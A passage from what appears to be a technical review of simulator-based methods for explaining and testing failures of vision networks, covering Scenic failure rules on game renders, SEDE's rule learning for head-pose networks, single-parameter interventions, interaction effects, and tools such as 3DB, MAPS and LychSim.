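Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, applied the rendering test to a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program describes many possible scenes. One of their programs puts a camera car at a fixed spot on the map of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It puts another car on a striped traffic island 5 to 20 metres ahead, rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. The time of day can be anywhere between 6:00 and 18:00. Anything the program doesn't specify, such as the weather or the other car's model and colour, takes a random value. The game then renders the scene, and SqueezeDet, a detector from 2017, draws a box around each car it finds.

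The detector's output for an image can be partly right, so the researchers computed an F1 score for each image, the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of the boxes. They counted the image as a failure unless the score was above 0.8. A single extra box in a scene with one car lowers the score to 0.67, which is a failure, but the detector can miss one car in a scene with four and still pass with 0.86. This may be one reason the scenario with four cars had by far the fewest failures.

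For each of four scenarios, Kim and colleagues rendered 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. They learned some rules with decision trees, which split the scenes on one feature at a time. They learned others with anchors, a method that starts from a single example and looks for conditions that keep the prediction the same while everything else varies. Rendering every variation would have taken too long, so they used a random forest (a collection of decision trees) in place of the game and the detector.

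The researchers then added each failure rule to its Scenic program as extra constraints and rendered 500 new images. The table shows the rule with the highest failure rate for each scenario.

| Scenario | Failure rule | Failures, original program | Failures, inside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car intruding over a traffic island | Car is a "Pranger" (a model in the game), within 8.84 m, x coordinate at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
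| 2. One car hiding another at a junction | After 7:30, any weather but "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3. Three cars merging, rising sun ahead | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, first car's heading at most 218°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. One car cutting in, another over the centre line | Three cars of one given model each, limits on three colour values | 10.4% | 57.3% |

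With 500 images, the margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain any of the four increases. Rules learned for correct detections raised the share of correct images in the first scenario from 65.3% to 89.4% on the 950 test images.

The early-morning condition in the third scenario's rule makes sense because the researchers had chosen a place where the sun would rise in front of the camera and cause glare. The first rule is more surprising because the detector did worse when the car was close. Its condition on the x coordinate largely restates the distance, since the camera car never moves, and would be meaningless on a different road.

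Other conditions appear to have no effect on whether the detector fails. In the second scenario, the rules for failures and for correct detections have the same conditions on the hour and the weather and differ only in the distance and the car model, so the hour and the weather can't explain why the detector fails in one case and succeeds in the other. The rendering test doesn't show this because it scores the rule as a whole. Finding out which conditions matter requires changing them one at a time.

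The fourth rule is very narrow. The program chooses cars at random from the game's 14 models, so three particular models appear together in one of every 2,744 scenes. The colour limits reduce this to about one in 180,000. Probably none of the 950 test images match the rule, so the only way to test it is to render scenes that do. The test shows that the rule is decent where it applies, but by the formula above it accounts for only about three in every 100,000 failures. For the first rule, the choice of car model alone limits recall to 18%. Kim and colleagues report that the recall of their failure rules on the test images was very low and sometimes zero. They also report that the best failure rules cover 69% to 96% of the feature space. These figures can't be shares of matching scenes, because a rule that requires one model out of 14 matches at most 7% of scenes.

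The researchers also tried to improve the rules with information from inside the detector, by marking which images produced a typical pattern of neuron activity. This improved the rules for correct detections but mostly made the failure rules worse. In the fourth scenario, the detector failed on 9.9% of the new images rendered from one of these failure rules, slightly less often than on images from the original program.

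Kim and colleagues suspect that the game caused the weak result in the second scenario. The game sometimes placed pedestrians close to the camera even though the program specified none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game had no way to remove these pedestrians and kept no record of them, so no rule could have referred to them.

The researchers planned to move to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for better control. But *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA can behave differently on the same input and does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it successfully placed. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), CARLA's results vary even when the random seed for the traffic stays the same. Both studies cover whole drives, in which small differences can build up, so the problem is presumably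 smaller for single images. For a rule about drives, it would be wise to run each scene several times.

### SEDE: rules for failures on photographs

Kim and colleagues had the scene parameters for every failure because all their images came from the game. Photographs lack these parameters, so Fahmy and colleagues (2022) use SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), a tool that searches for rendered images resembling the failing photographs and learns rules from their parameters.

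The researchers used two head-pose networks, one for each IEE simulator (IEE-Faces and IEE-Humans), and a landmark network that works with IEE-Faces. They trained all three on rendered images, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of renders and photographs. The head-pose photographs came from BIWI, a dataset of over 15,000 pictures of 20 people turning their heads in front of a Kinect motion sensor, labelled with head angles. Only two people sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver. The researchers used one for training and the other for testing, so all 500 test photographs show the same face. The two head-pose networks classified 51.65% and 51.03% of them correctly. The landmark network was right on 80.06% of 1,000 photographs supplied by IEE.

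SEDE uses HUDD to cluster the photographs on which each network fails. This produced 10 clusters for the IEE-Faces head-pose network, 11 for the IEE-Humans head-pose network and 10 for the landmark network, 31 in all.

**Searching for similar renders.** For each cluster, SEDE runs a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly mixing and altering them. Here the population is 25 scenes, each a list of parameter values. In every round, the program renders the new scenes, runs the network on them and computes their heatmaps. A render belongs to the cluster if its heatmap is at least as close to the heatmap of the cluster's most central photograph as the outermost photograph's heatmap is. Among scenes outside the cluster, the algorithm favors those closer to it. Once all 25 are inside, it favors those that differ most from one another.

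This variety prevents accidents like the blue-eyed faces mentioned earlier. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* also measures the diversity of the failures it finds, because a search may return many scenes that differ only slightly in the orientation of a piece of luggage.

The network may not fail on the renders from the first search, so a second search looks for a failing scene near each one, still inside the cluster. For each failing scene, a third search looks for a nearby scene that the network gets right. A pair might consist of a head at 52 degrees that the network misclassifies and a nearly identical head at 49 degrees that it classifies correctly. A rule learner can learn much more about where the failures begin from such a pair than from two unrelated scenes.

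**Learning the rule.** SEDE gives the failing and passing scenes to PART, a rule-learning algorithm from 1998. PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most scenes into a rule, removes those scenes and starts again with the rest. The result is a list in which the first matching line applies. Fahmy and colleagues give this example:

1. Horizontal head angle above 50.34°: failure.
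2. Horizontal head angle below 13.34°: correct.
3. Tilt above 60° and horizontal head angle above 30°: failure.
4. Tilt of 60° or less: correct.
5. Everything else: failure.

A head turned by 40° and tilted by 65° matches the third line, so PART predicts a failure. A head turned by 20° with the same tilt matches none of the first four lines, but the fifth and last line also predicts a failure. Taken together, the list predicts that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34°, or if it is turned by at least 13.34° and tilted by more than 60°. The 30° limit makes no difference because the fifth line covers the heads that the third one misses.

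PART uses only parameters that separate failing scenes from passing ones. If all the heads in a cluster look up, both heads in each close pair will usually look up too, so PART will leave out the vertical angle. Fahmy and colleagues consider such shared properties important for describing the failures, so for every parameter PART leaves out, they add the range it covers in the failing scenes, such as a vertical angle above 10°. The finished rule therefore includes some conditions that separate failures from correct outputs and others that only describe the region searched.

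The learner also has few examples, at most about 25 failing and 25 passing scenes per cluster. Each scene is described by 13 or 23 parameters, and with so many, one may separate the two groups by chance. This alone is reason to test the rules on new images.

### Five hundred images per rule

Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 new images for each of 26 rules (five clusters had dropped out by then) and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 500 random images. For the head-pose network that uses IEE-Faces, accuracy was 87.0% on the random images and between 6.2% and 79.8% on the images rendered to match a rule. The table gives these results as failure rates, and the failure rate on a rule's images is that rule's precision.

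| Network | Rules | Failures, random scenes | Failures inside the rules (range) | Median | Rules with over 50% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 7 | 13.0% | 20.2% to 93.8% | 40.2% | 2 |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 10 | 14.8% | 33.4% to 66.0% | 49.6% | 4 |
| Landmarks, IEE-Faces | 9 | 56.8% | 60.8% to 98.0% | 70.0% | 9 |

According to Fisher's exact test, accuracy fell significantly for 25 of the 26 rules. The exception was a landmark rule with an accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 43.2% on random images. (Some of the printed p-values don't fit the accuracies next to them, but recalculating them for 500 images on each side gives the same count.)

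With this many images, a rule can be statistically significant without being useful. The weakest head-pose rule passed the significance test even though the network was right on 79.8% of the scenes that the rule classifies as unsafe. An engineer could hardly use that rule to describe when the network fails. The two best rules for the same network had a precision of 90% and 94% and would be very useful. Every landmark rule has a failure rate above 50%, but the landmark network also fails on more than half of all random renders.

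The comparison with random scenes also does not show which part of a rule accounts for the failures. A rule's added ranges restrict the new images to the neighbourhood of one cluster, where the network may do badly whether or not the PART conditions hold. A better comparison would use images that fall within the added ranges but violate the PART conditions. If the network failed equally often on those, the PART conditions would not help explain the failures. Fahmy and colleagues do not report such a test.

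The test takes much less time than the search before it. At the rendering speeds given earlier, 500 images take just under three hours with IEE-Faces and about 14 with IEE-Humans. The three searches together took 80 hours per cluster with IEE-Faces and 400 with IEE-Humans. For the 11 clusters of the second head-pose network, that is 4,400 hours, or six months on a single machine, although several machines can work on different clusters at once.

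### Clusters out of the simulator's reach

The search found matching renders for 27 of the 31 clusters. Three of the other four belong to the head-pose network and one to the landmark network, all with the IEE-Faces simulator. Fahmy and colleagues think that IEE-Faces has too few parameters to reproduce what these photographs show. With IEE-Humans, which has 23 parameters compared with 13 for IEE-Faces, the search found matches for all 11 clusters. The choice of search algorithm also matters, since two alternatives they tried found matches for only 26 and 23 of the 31 clusters.

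The researchers also dropped a cluster from the IEE-Humans network. The search had found renders with heatmaps similar to those of the photographs, but the network didn't fail on any of them. The researchers suggest that jewellery, which the simulator can't generate, may have caused the failures. Nobody tested this, for example by photographing the same person without the jewellery. The case still shows that a render can closely resemble the failing photographs by SEDE's measure and lack whatever made the network fail.

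SEDE therefore has no rule for five of the 31 clusters. These may interest a safety engineer most, because they probably involve something the simulator's designers had not thought of. The engineer can at least identify these clusters from SEDE's failure to reproduce them.

### From the render back to the photograph

The 500-image test confirms most of the rules for rendered images, but Fahmy and colleagues set out to explain failures on photographs, and only the heatmaps connect the renders to the photographs. The researchers found that renders from the first search were closer to the centre of their cluster than random failing renders were, by 81%, 55% and 25% on average for the three networks. But the search had been minimising this distance, so the result mostly shows that the search worked.

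Fahmy and colleagues could have checked the rules for the head-pose networks much more directly. BIWI gives the head angles for every photograph, and they used these angles to assign each photograph to its class, but they did not compare the angles with the rules.

Suppose a rule applies to heads turned by more than 50 degrees, and its cluster contains about two dozen photographs. If nearly all of them have a horizontal angle above 50 degrees, the search has found the right region. If their angles lie between 15 and 30 degrees, the rule describes a different kind of failure that happens to produce similar heatmaps. One could then compute the failure rate among all test photographs above 50 degrees, including the ones the network got right, which would be the precision of the rule's head-angle condition on photographs. Both datasets would have to measure angles from the same zero position,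 and the check would cover only the three head angles, since BIWI has no lamp positions. It would still have taken almost no time compared with months of rendering.

A similar check may be possible for driving scenes. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents an algorithm that takes a Scenic program and finds the labelled videos that match it. One could write a failure rule in Scenic, collect the real recordings that match it, and run the detector on them. However, labelling errors can cause wrong matches, as they did in one of the study's four scenarios.

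### What the retraining gains show

SEDE also uses its rules to improve the network. Fahmy and colleagues rendered 50 images for each rule and added them to all the real training photographs and 5% of the original rendered images. They retrained each network three times, kept the version with the best accuracy on the real test photographs, and repeated the procedure ten times. For comparison, they did the same with images chosen by HUDD and with random renders. The table gives the average accuracy on photographs.

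| Network | Before | Random renders | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

These encouraging results are the only ones in the study that connect the rules with real failures. Only SEDE improved all three networks, and it beat the better of the two alternatives by 6 to 10 percentage points on each. With IEE-Faces, the other two methods made the networks worse. The researchers suggest that this simulator's less realistic images rarely contain the conditions that cause failures unless someone deliberately includes them.

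The size of the gains is less certain. SEDE derived its rules from failures on the test photographs, and the researchers used the same photographs to pick the best of each three networks, so accuracy on photographs of new people could be lower. HUDD's images had the same two advantages, so these can't easily explain SEDE's lead over HUDD. The head-pose test also used only 500 photographs, all of one person, and the gain of 4.5 points is about 22 of them.

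Even a genuine gain in accuracy does not identify the cause of the failures. Suppose the network fails on all heads turned by more than 50 degrees, but the rule says "turned by more than 50 degrees with the lamp on the left". Training on images rendered from this rule would still reduce the network's mistakes because many of them show turned heads, even though the lamp had nothing to do with the failures. The researchers also added the images for all of a network's rules at once, so the improvement cannot be traced to particular rules. Retraining with the images from a single rule could show whether the failures in its own cluster fall more than those in the other clusters. The lamp would still need a separate test, with images of turned heads lit from the right.

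### Explanations from language models

In some recent work, a language model proposes the explanation and a simulator tests it. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) gives a language model data from a failed simulated drive, such as the map, the weather, the other road users and the outcome. The model returns possible causes, its uncertainty about them and the conditions that new scenes should preserve. The researchers treat this output only as a candidate explanation, and use fixed rules and simulator runs to decide whether the new scenes are correct.

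*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) describes a related approach for control software, which does not involve vision. Starting from a failure, the tool generates changed inputs that make the system work again, confirms them in the simulator and summarises them as a region of safe values. The rules that Kim and colleagues learned for correct detections have a similar purpose.

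*SPHINX* (2026) uses a language model to turn a diagnosed type of driving failure into a plan for a scene, which then becomes a program in Scenic or a simulator's own scripting language. It accepts a scene only if the simulator can run it, the scene is physically possible and the other traffic obeys the rules of the road. Without these checks, the scene rather than the driving system might cause an accident.

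SPHINX also checks for the specific failure named in the diagnosis, while the earlier tests counted other failures too. When Kim and colleagues rendered 500 images for a rule about one car hiding another, an image could count as a failure, and so raise the rule's score, because the detector mistook a pedestrian for a car. SEDE's test likewise counts every head-pose error on images that fit a rule, even if it differs from the mistake the network made on the photographs.

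## Changing one scene parameter at a time

The rendering test scores a rule as a whole, so each condition in the rule still needs its own test. To test a condition about the lamp, an engineer can take a failing scene, move only the lamp and render the scene again. This would be hard to do with a real driver, who would blink or shift in the seat between photographs.

### The effect of one parameter

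The failure indicator F(θ) is 1 if the network fails on scene θ and 0 otherwise. If a model's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, F(θ) can instead be the share of wrong answers over several runs.

Let θ[j→v] be the scene θ with parameter j set to the value v and everything else unchanged. The average effect of this change over N scenes is

effect = (1/N) Σₙ ( F(θₙ[j→v]) − F(θₙ) ).

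Suppose the network fails on 90 of 200 scenes with the lamp on the left, and on 30 of the same 200 after the engineer moves the lamp to the front. The net effect on the failure rate is (30 − 90)/200, or −30 percentage points. Moving the lamp may have fixed 70 failures and caused 10 new ones, for example by producing glare on the driver's glasses.

When an explanation attributes failures to the lamp's position, the engineer can test whether resetting the lamp removes the failure and whether moving it to the left creates a failure in a scene that the network gets right. The average doesn't directly measure either effect. In the example, resetting the lamp removes the failure in 70 of 90 failing scenes, or 78%. To test the second effect, the engineer takes other scenes, in which the lamp is in front and the output is correct, and moves the lamp to the left. If hardly any of them then fail, the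 left-hand lamp causes failures only in combination with something else in the scene.

The removal test needs a control because some scenes fail by such a small margin that almost any change to the picture would return the network to the correct class. The engineer should also move the lamp a similar distance while keeping it on the left side. If that repairs 40 of the 90 failures, much of the 78% repair rate comes from changing the picture at all rather than from moving the lamp off the left side.

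### Imposing a change on scenes that pass

Most published experiments address the second question. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. For each object, they picked 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly. They then gave one pose parameter 100 new random values while holding the others constant. The table shows the medians across objects.

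| Parameter changed | Failures after the change | Smallest change that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

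These rates depend on the values chosen. Alcorn and colleagues drew the angles from the full circle, so many of the new scenes show a bus standing on its nose or lying on its roof. An engineer concerned with upright buses would use a narrower range and would presumably find fewer failures. The correctly classified starting poses were also probably close to misclassified ones, since the network was right on only 3.09% of random poses for the median object.

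The same study compared bright, medium and dark lighting on random poses. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between the three settings. Alcorn and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is low under any light, but the design was unlikely to detect an effect of lighting, because a scene that already fails in medium light can't fail any more when the light is dimmed. The comparison leaves open whether lighting matters for a bus in an ordinary pose.

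In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) choose an easy reference setting, such as a camera looking down at 45 degrees, and keep only the scenes that a network classifies correctly there. They then change one parameter and measure the share of these scenes that the network still classifies correctly. One minus that share is the rate at which the change creates failures.

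They needed this because they were comparing networks trained on photographs, which do much worse on renders. The ten networks scored between 81% and 87% on ImageNet photographs but only 21% to 43% on the 272,000 rendered images. Starting from correct outputs leaves out failures that happen simply because a render looks unfamiliar. With the camera moved directly above the object, the best network kept about 73% of its correct answers. (An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.)

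A drawback of this measure is that it evaluates each network on a different set of scenes. A weak network may initially get only the easiest scenes right and still get them all right after the change, while a better one also gets harder scenes right at first and then fails on some of them. The distortion is small when the networks have similar initial accuracy, as in the test of object size, where the largest networks of the two types began at 93.8% and 90.5%. Ruiz and colleagues also mention the reverse measure, the share of wrong outputs that become correct, but do not use it in their main comparison.

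Changing surface texture has one of the largest effects of any imposed change. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library for experiments of this kind. The user supplies 3D models and backgrounds, picks or programs the parameters to vary, and chooses a method for selecting combinations. 3DB renders the scenes in Blender, runs the network on them and stores each output with the parameters used. In all their experiments, Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier that gets 69.8% of ImageNet photographs right.

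The texture experiment used eight objects, including a teapot and a hammer, each wrapped in turn in seven animal skins such as zebra and crocodile. On images that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90% to 95% with every skin. The new outputs usually matched the skin instead of the object. The network clearly relies on texture, but texture may not be the reason for its mistakes on teapots with ordinary surfaces. Testing that would require starting with teapots the network gets wrong and giving them a more typical surface.

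### Two parameters that matter only together

Changing one parameter at a time can miss the cause entirely. Take an invented head-pose network with these failure rates:

| | Lamp in front | Lamp far to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Head in an easy pose | 5% | 10% |
| Head in a hard pose | 8% | 60% |

An engineer who starts from the easy pose with the lamp in front and changes one thing at a time will find that the hard pose adds 3 points and the lamp adds 5. Neither looks important. If the two effects simply added up, the network would fail on 5 + 3 + 5 = 13% of scenes with both. It actually fails on 60%, and the difference is the interaction:

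60 − 8 − 10 + 5 = 47 percentage points.

Each parameter has a much larger effect when the test starts from the scenes with both. Moving the lamp back to the front lowers the failure rate from 60% to 8%, and changing the pose lowers it from 60% to 10%. Each change alone removes at least 50 points, although making both removes only 55. If a tool had named just the lamp, the removal test would strongly support that explanation without revealing that the pose is equally necessary. Testing in both directions exposes the problem. Moving the lamp to the front removes 52 points in scenes with both, but moving it away from the front adds only 5 in scenes with neither, so the lamp's effect must depend on something else.

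The average effect over random scenes hides this too. If one scene in ten has the hard pose, regardless of where the lamp is, moving the lamp to the side adds 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 52 = 9.7 points on average. That average is correct, but the effect is 52 points for drivers in the hard pose and 5 points for the rest.

Measuring a suspected interaction is practical. With 500 separate scenes in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the 47 points is about six points, and IEE-Faces would take about 11 hours to produce the 2,000 images. Searching for unsuspected interactions takes longer. IEE-Faces has 13 parameters, and with two values for each, changing them singly and in pairs takes 92 images, or half an hour, per starting scene. Testing all combinations would take 8,192 images, or 45 hours, per starting scene.

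Leclerc and colleagues found an interaction of this kind when they varied the size of an orange together with the background. The network was generally very accurate at twice the normal magnification, but failed in front of one brightly lit mountain landscape. They found this failure because they rendered every combination of the two parameters, and testing magnification only on the other backgrounds would have missed it.

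### Parameters that set the correct answer

Changing head angle in a head-pose task, or gaze angle in a gaze task, also changes the correct answer, so a change in F can be misleading.

Suppose the head is at 11 degrees, just past the 10-degree border between straight and turned heads, and the network outputs "straight". When the engineer resets the angle to 0, the network still outputs "straight", but the failure disappears because the correct class has changed. A network that outputs "straight" for every picture would fail on all turned heads and on no straight ones, so resetting the angle would remove every failure. An engineer might conclude that large angles cause the network to make errors, when its output does not depend on the picture at all.

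One remedy is to change the angle without crossing a border, for instance from 11 to 30 degrees. The correct class stays the same, and if the failure goes away, closeness to the border was part of the reason. It also helps to report the network's output before and after the change, not only whether it was right. For a network that locates landmarks, the correct coordinates move with the head, but the size of the error can still be compared. This comparison needs care, because moving the camera back shrinks the face in the picture, so the same relative error is fewer pixels and may fall below the four-pixel limit.

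Another way to avoid the problem is to study a task whose correct answer doesn't depend on pose. In face verification, the network decides whether two pictures show the same person, and turning the head doesn't change who it is. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* reports a clean experiment of this type. The researchers trained one network on about 491,000 photographs of faces and two others on the same collection without faces turned far to one side. They then rendered 25 artificial people from the front and with the head turned by varying amounts, keeping face shape, skin texture and expression fixed. For each pair of pictures, they measured the similarity between the network's internal vectors, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows how far the similarity for the other two networks fell below that of the network trained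 on all the photographs.

| Faces missing from training | Profile, negative side | Facing the camera | Profile, positive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to the negative side | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Turned to the positive side | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Both networks were weakest on the side missing from their training, so changing the pose in the renderer exposed a weakness that came from training on real photographs. The 0.10 in the top row is harder to explain. The researchers attribute the general disadvantage of these two networks to having about 10% fewer training images, but the other network had nearly as few and lost only 0.01 on the side it had been trained on. The sweep also measures only similarity, so it doesn't show how many pairs the networks would have misjudged.

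### Changing everything at once

The same researchers also used a search program to change 30 shape parameters, 30 texture parameters and two head angles together. The program looked for a face that the network would fail to match with a frontal picture of the same face. Of 100 searches against their main network, 51 succeeded. Random sampling of the same parameters produced one failure in 1,000 tries. The search produced about four times as many failures per step as random sampling did per try, but this ratio is very uncertain because it is based on a single random failure.

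The faces that the search found suggest that shape and pose interact. One shape parameter tucks in the jaw, which hardly shows from the front but is obvious in profile. The researchers think this makes the front and profile pictures look like different people. They could have tested this by resetting that parameter in the failing faces and rendering them again. Without this test, the search provides only a list of failures and a plausible explanation for them, much like the clusters discussed earlier.

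*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018), an early study of commercial software, has a similar gap. It tested face detection services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ on rendered pictures of an artificial person, varying skin tone, wrinkles, two head angles, and how far the mouth was open and the eyes closed, all at once. A search that concentrated on promising regions found 724 missed faces in 800 tries, compared with 503 for random sampling. The missed faces tended to have darker and, to a lesser extent, older skin.

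The skin-tone result agrees with earlier findings on photographs, which the researchers cite, but the rendered evidence is weaker than it could be. The difference between skin tones was visible after 1,000 pictures from the search but not after 1,000 random ones. As with the blue-eyed faces, the search may have paired dark skin with difficult head angles much more often than chance would. Rendering each missed face again with lighter skin and the same pose would have shown whether skin tone caused the miss, and would have required at most one extra picture per failure. The researchers also did not vary the lighting, although skin tone and light together determine how bright a face appears.

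Head pose also partly defines the correct answer here. The head could turn by up to 145 degrees, where the camera captures mostly the back of it. It isn't clear that a face detector should find anything at that angle, yet the study counts every undetected head as a miss.

In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) searched for racial and gender biases in commercial systems using faces from a generative network instead of a renderer. Such a network learns from photographs and makes very realistic pictures, but it has no separate lighting or camera settings to hold fixed. Changing the skin tone may therefore also change the hair or lighting if these varied with skin tone in the training data.

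### One parameter, several visible changes

Changing one scene parameter can change several features of the image, even when the simulator holds every other parameter fixed. For example, when the head turns under a fixed lamp, the shadow of the nose moves across the cheek, one eye may go dark and an ear comes into view. If the network then fails, the head angle caused the failure in the sense of the formula, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the new view or the new shadows were responsible.

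Three renders of the same face can show whether a network fails because of the viewing angle or the shadows. In the first, the head turns 30 degrees and the lamp stays still, which changes both the view and the shadows. In the second, the lamp moves with the head, so only the view changes. In the third, the head stays still and the lamp moves 30 degrees the other way, so only the shadows change. If the network fails only in the first and third renders, the shadows cause the failure. The second render has to change two parameters at once because the simulator's parameters do not match the features a network may react to.

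Ruiz and colleagues tried something similar with household objects in a rendered kitchen. They circled the camera around the object, and in a separate experiment they turned the object in front of a fixed camera. ConvNext, a convolutional network, did better than Swin, a transformer, in both, but by a smaller margin when only the object turned. They infer that ConvNext also copes better with changes in lighting. They may be right, but circling the camera also changes which part of the kitchen is behind the object, so the background could also explain the difference. Turning the object also changes the lighting on it, because the window then lights another side, so Ruiz and colleagues claim only to have partly separated the two.

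The background experiments in 3DB have the same difficulty. Each background is a panoramic photograph that also lights the scene, so replacing a pier with a factory yard changes both what is behind the object and the light on it. Average accuracy was five times lower on the pier. For a coffee mug rendered in 408 environments, the network did best in front of skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities. Leclerc and colleagues attribute this to clutter and show that accuracy tends to be lower where the background contains more edges. But indoor and outdoor scenes also differ in lighting. One could separate the two effects by lighting the mug from the same panorama throughout and changing only the background shown behind it.

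Some newer simulators make such separations easier. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. It has separate settings for the light's colour, the light's direction and the strength of highlights, and a switch for the shadows cast by the arm and objects. An experimenter can change the light's direction with the shadows off and see how much of the effect of direction remains.

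### From a drop in accuracy to a cause: the coffee mug

3DB also provides a good example of following up an observation with an intervention. The program can record which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. Leclerc and colleagues used this to compute the network's accuracy when a given part of an object was visible, and found that accuracy on the mug was lower when the camera could see inside it. This is only an association, because the camera sees the inside of a mug mainly from above, and that view may be difficult for other reasons.

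The researchers noticed that mugs in the ImageNet training photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network relied on the coffee to recognize them. So they added a parameter that could fill the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered different mixtures from viewpoints that showed the inside. The network's output stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and it shifted towards "bucket" with more water and towards "cup" or "pill bottle" with more milk. One of the researchers went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

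The viewpoint was fixed within each comparison, so the view from above cannot explain these changes, and the contents do affect the output. However, the 20.7% does not measure how much of the original drop in accuracy the contents explain, because it counts every change of output, including a change from "bucket" to "cup", which are both wrong. A more useful figure would be the share of failures with an empty mug that disappear when coffee is added.

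The network recognised the mug in only 13.4% of renders, even in an easy pose on a plain white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet photographs of mugs. The missing coffee and the particular 3D model may both be reasons. Because the network failed so often at the start, the mug is better suited to testing whether a change repairs failures. The lemon and the baseball, which the network recognised every time in the same conditions, would be better for testing whether a change creates them. Leclerc and colleagues also recreated some of their other scenes with real objects, to see whether the network failed on the same ones.

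### Tests since 2025

Researchers can now run these experiments on far more objects. For MAPS, Galella and colleagues collected 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes and built a Blender program with nine parameters: four for the camera, three for the lamp, and the colour and saturation of a plain background. They first checked that every object was recognisable, because otherwise they could mistake errors caused by a badly made 3D model for a weakness of the network. A search program found settings at which one of three networks classified the object correctly for all but five objects. Those five were mostly long, thin objects, such as a bullet train, that took up very few pixels. A network recognised all five once the search could bring the camera closer.

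Galella and colleagues then chose 100 classes, rendered 5,000 images of each object and used regression to estimate how strongly each parameter affected each of 20 networks. Camera distance and elevation mattered most for all the networks, however accurate they were on ImageNet. But such a ranking depends on the range chosen for each parameter. Camera distance ran from 1 to 8 units, and many objects must be tiny at the far end. With a range of 1 to 2, some other parameter might have come first. A regression with one term per parameter also estimates only average effects, so it would miss most of an interaction like the one between lamp and pose.

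All 20 networks were trained only on ImageNet, and they range from AlexNet to designs from about 2022. The results therefore may not apply to the vision-language models of 2026, which were trained on much larger collections of images and text.

*LychSim*, released in May 2026, is meant for a wider range of models. It runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5, which has more realistic scenes than most of the simulators described so far, and users control it with short Python commands. It records how much of each object is hidden behind other things or cut off by the edge of the picture. This helps separate causes, because moving the camera often changes both the view of an object and how much of it is hidden. A language model can also operate the simulator, looking around the scene and moving objects. The paper mentions two benchmarks built on LychSim, Unreal3DSpace and PerceptualTaxonomy, which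 test how well models reason about the contents of 3D scenes.

The researchers' own demonstration uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images. A search program moves the camera around an object and learns which viewpoints make the model's outline overlap least with the true one. The researchers show several failures on common objects in simple surroundings but report no failure rates, and the search looks only for bad viewpoints. With little extra work, one could turn these examples into a test by returning the camera to an ordinary viewpoint, counting how many outlines recover, and then imposing the bad viewpoint on other objects that the model had outlined well.

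## Planting failures whose cause is known

Some researchers test explanation tools by planting failures, for example by making a network fail on faces with sunglasses, and checking whether a tool finds the cause. They do this because changing one scene parameter shows only how that parameter affects a network's output in the scenes tested. Judging a tool this way would require a complete list of the causes it should have found, which nobody has. The simulator's records can't provide that list because they describe only the scene.

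### Editing images until the network fails

Attaoui and colleagues used planted failures in their comparison of 99 clustering methods, mentioned earlier. Each method, or pipeline, describes an image with numbers, optionally compresses the description, and then clusters the images. The descriptions come from 11 sources:

- four networks pre-trained on ImageNet (VGG16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each used either as it was or after fine-tuning on the images of the task;
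- an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them;
- two types of heatmap, one of them HUDD's.

Each pipeline applies principal component analysis, UMAP (which places similar images close together on a two-dimensional map), or no compression. It then clusters the images with DBSCAN, its variant HDBSCAN, or K-means, which divides the images among a fixed number of central points. This gives 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 pipelines.

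The researchers tested them on failures of six networks. The gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks work on rendered images, as does a network that detects unattended children on a car's rear seats. The other two predict a steering angle and the positions of other cars from photographs of the road.

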